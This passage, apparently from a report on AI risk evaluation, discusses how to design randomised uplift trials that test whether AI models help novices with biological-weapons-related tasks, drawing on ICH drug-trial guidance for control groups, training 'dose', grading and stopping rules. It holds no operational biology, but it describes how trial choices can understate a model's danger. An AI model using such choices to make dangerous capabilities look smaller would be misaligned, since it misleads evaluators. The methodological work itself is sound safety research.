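The model is over the limit, but its users' success rate hasn't changed, since 27 successes among the 50 people originally assigned is also 54%. The verdict changed because the specification added a control group without AI, enlarged the sample and removed the option of treating an unclear result as a pass.

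The developer could fairly complain that 15 of the 29 points come from models already on the market, many of them made by other companies. The specification shows this but doesn't determine who should act on it. The verdict also depends on M. If M were 25 points, the result would be undetermined, and if it were 40, the model would pass comfortably.

### Sharing, reusing and outsourcing the control group

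The four groups in this example add up to 800 people for one band and one model. Developers could recruit fewer people by sharing a control group. If four developers each run a trial with 200 people using their model and 200 without AI, they need 1,600 people in total. One shared control group of 300 and four treatment groups of 150 would give each developer roughly the same precision with 900 people.

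Sharing a control group also spreads its errors to every comparison. If the 300 controls happened to be unusually able, all four models would look safer than they are. The controls must also be what ICH calls concurrent, meaning drawn from the same population and tested over the same period, but developers finish their models at different times. METR (2026) suggests a possible solution, a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models come out. Each new participant could be assigned at random to the control group or to any model under test. METR also proposes that companies pool the money or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. However, a shared trial would let readers rank rival models by how much they help with biological weapons, and no company wants its model to rank highest.

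Reusing an old control group is cheaper still. In drug trials, ICH would limit such external controls to dramatic effects, diseases with a highly predictable course and objective outcomes, because researchers can't make the groups comparable. It notes that untreated patients from the past tend to do worse than similar control patients in a randomised trial, which exaggerates a drug's benefit. The same bias in an uplift study would exaggerate the danger, which errs on the side of caution, but an old control group could equally be stronger than today's participants, which would understate the danger.

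Some of ICH's precautions would help. Researchers should pick the stored group before they compare any results, and independent graders should mark old and new work together without knowing which is which. When several stored groups are available, ICH suggests requiring a new drug to beat the most successful one. A claim of low uplift should instead hold against the least successful one.

A small fresh control group is a weak check on whether stored controls are out of date. If 25% of 200 stored controls succeeded, a comparison with 50 new ones has a margin of error of about 13 points. It would miss most shifts smaller than that, and the limit in the example is only 15 points. Stored controls are therefore better suited to quick checks between full trials than to clearing a model.

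The third alternative is for an independent body to find, screen and pay the participants and assign them to groups, while the developer supplies only the model. Heres and colleagues proposed milder measures for drug trials, such as naming outside experts who advise on doses and letting regulators see the protocol before a study begins.

An outside body would remove the temptation to recruit conveniently weak or strong participants, but it would struggle to find enough novices. People who take part repeatedly stop being novices, so each could serve only once. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get about 530 participants, and at that rate an 800-person trial needs more than 10,000 invitations. The body would also need its own funding, because a contractor that depends on a developer for its next job has a reason to keep that developer happy.

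### Cost, secrecy, realism and age

An 800-person trial would cost about $10 million at Active Site's cost of about $12,000 per participant. The actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed, and a study in which people only write plans would be cheaper still. Finding the time would be harder than finding the money, so a full specification would suit the periodic trials METR proposes better than a test of every release.

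*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that some teams will find its requirements demanding, but rejects a lighter version because strength in one part of a study can't make up for a gap in another. Instead, it proposes making compliance easier with templates and sample-size calculators. These would help with planning, but teams would still have to recruit and pay participants.

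Secrecy is a better objection to publishing results than to following a standard. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. In a biological study, the tasks, marking schemes and participants' plans may well need protection, but the number of participants, their training and pay, the list of resources and the decision rule don't reveal how to make anything. It would be equally harmless to publish the scores of people alone, the model alone and both together, with uplift ratios and confidence intervals, as Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to do in their system cards.

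Even with a standard, outsiders would have to take the secret parts of a study on trust. The 33 guidelines set out four levels of openness: disclosing what the researchers did, sharing the data and materials, having an independent party verify them, and having others repeat the work. The first three levels are cumulative, so verification comes after sharing. That order doesn't suit dangerous tasks, where public sharing may never be possible and an inspector with security clearance would have to verify the study without it.

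A supervised room and a fixed list of websites are also very different from an attacker's circumstances. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* points out that some threats come from groups or institutions, and a standard for individuals would miss what a model adds to a team. ICH reports a similar complaint that drug trials are too artificial to predict results in ordinary practice, but says nobody has established whether this limits how far their findings apply. Developers could add a more realistic group as long as it didn't replace a required one. Even so, the specification would be better for comparing how much different models help than for estimating the chance of a real attack.

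Rules that name tools and prices also go out of date. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) still publishes ICH's guideline, on the page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*, and it has lasted partly because it contains principles rather than specific values. An AI standard could likewise keep its rules in one document and its tool lists, wages and margins in a separate schedule with an expiry date. When a new list replaces an old one, a trial could run both side by side. If 25% of controls succeed with the old list and 28% with the new one, then about 3 points of any later fall in uplift probably come from the list.

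Someone has to revise the schedule quickly. The open-science guidelines that the 33 guidelines take as a model appeared in 2015 and were substantially updated only in 2025, and a list of permitted chatbots would be useless long before ten years had passed.

### What the research team would still decide

**Screening.** Two students who have each taken one biology course can differ widely in ability. A team that rejects applicants for poor availability, weak English or a bad score on a sample task also changes the average ability within an experience band. ICH advises that someone who doesn't know the group assignments decide who is eligible, which prevents the team from favouring one group. The team could still choose, for both groups, people who are too weak to use the model's advice or too strong to need it.

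Telling participants to "check everything the model tells you" could produce different results from telling the same people to "use the model as much as you can." A standard could supply the exact wording, but instructions for writing a plan won't suit eight weeks of laboratory work.

**Training in AI use.** Training is the closest thing an uplift study has to a drug dose. ICH warns that a drug may look ineffective because the trial used too low a dose, and four hours of training may likewise be too little to show a model's effect. ICH recommends testing several doses, and an uplift study could do the same by giving different groups no training, four hours or 20 hours. If results are about the same after four hours as after 20, four is probably enough. If they are still rising at 20, the trial has not measured the model's full effect.

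Testing three amounts of training triples the number of treatment groups, so most teams will pick one. Heres and colleagues suggested that a drug company ask its competitor to recommend the dose of the competitor's drug, because the manufacturer knows it best. In a risk assessment, the developer knows its model best but may prefer that participants use it badly. Someone who expects high uplift, perhaps a researcher at a safety institute, would be a better choice to design the training.

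**Grading.** The 33 guidelines recommend hiding from graders who wrote what, shuffling the order of the work, and reaching a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as 0.70 on a common scale where 1 is perfect. Graders who agree can still all be too strict. Active Site's lowering of its pass mark for virus production was fair to both groups, but it changed how many people passed and therefore how precisely the trial could measure uplift.

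Results can also vary with the choice of analysis. The 33 guidelines cite research in which independent researchers reanalysed published social-science data with methods they could justify. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the same number. A rule based on a numerical margin would be subject to this variation, so the standard would have to specify the calculation as well as the margin.

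**Stopping.** ICH gives the example of comparing a fast-acting painkiller with a longer-lasting one for dental pain, where the result depends on whether the trial gives most weight to the first hours or to later ones. The measured uplift from an AI model that mainly speeds people up also depends on timing. Suppose that 30% of people with the model and 10% of the controls have finished a task after four weeks, and that the figures are 45% and 35% after eight. The uplift falls from 20 points to 10, so with M at 15 and large enough groups, the model fails at four weeks and passes at eight.

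A standard can require researchers to register a trial's end date, which at least stops them from watching the results and ending the trial when the gap between groups suits them. It can't set the right date for every task, because that depends on how long a real attacker would keep trying and how long volunteers can be persuaded to stay.
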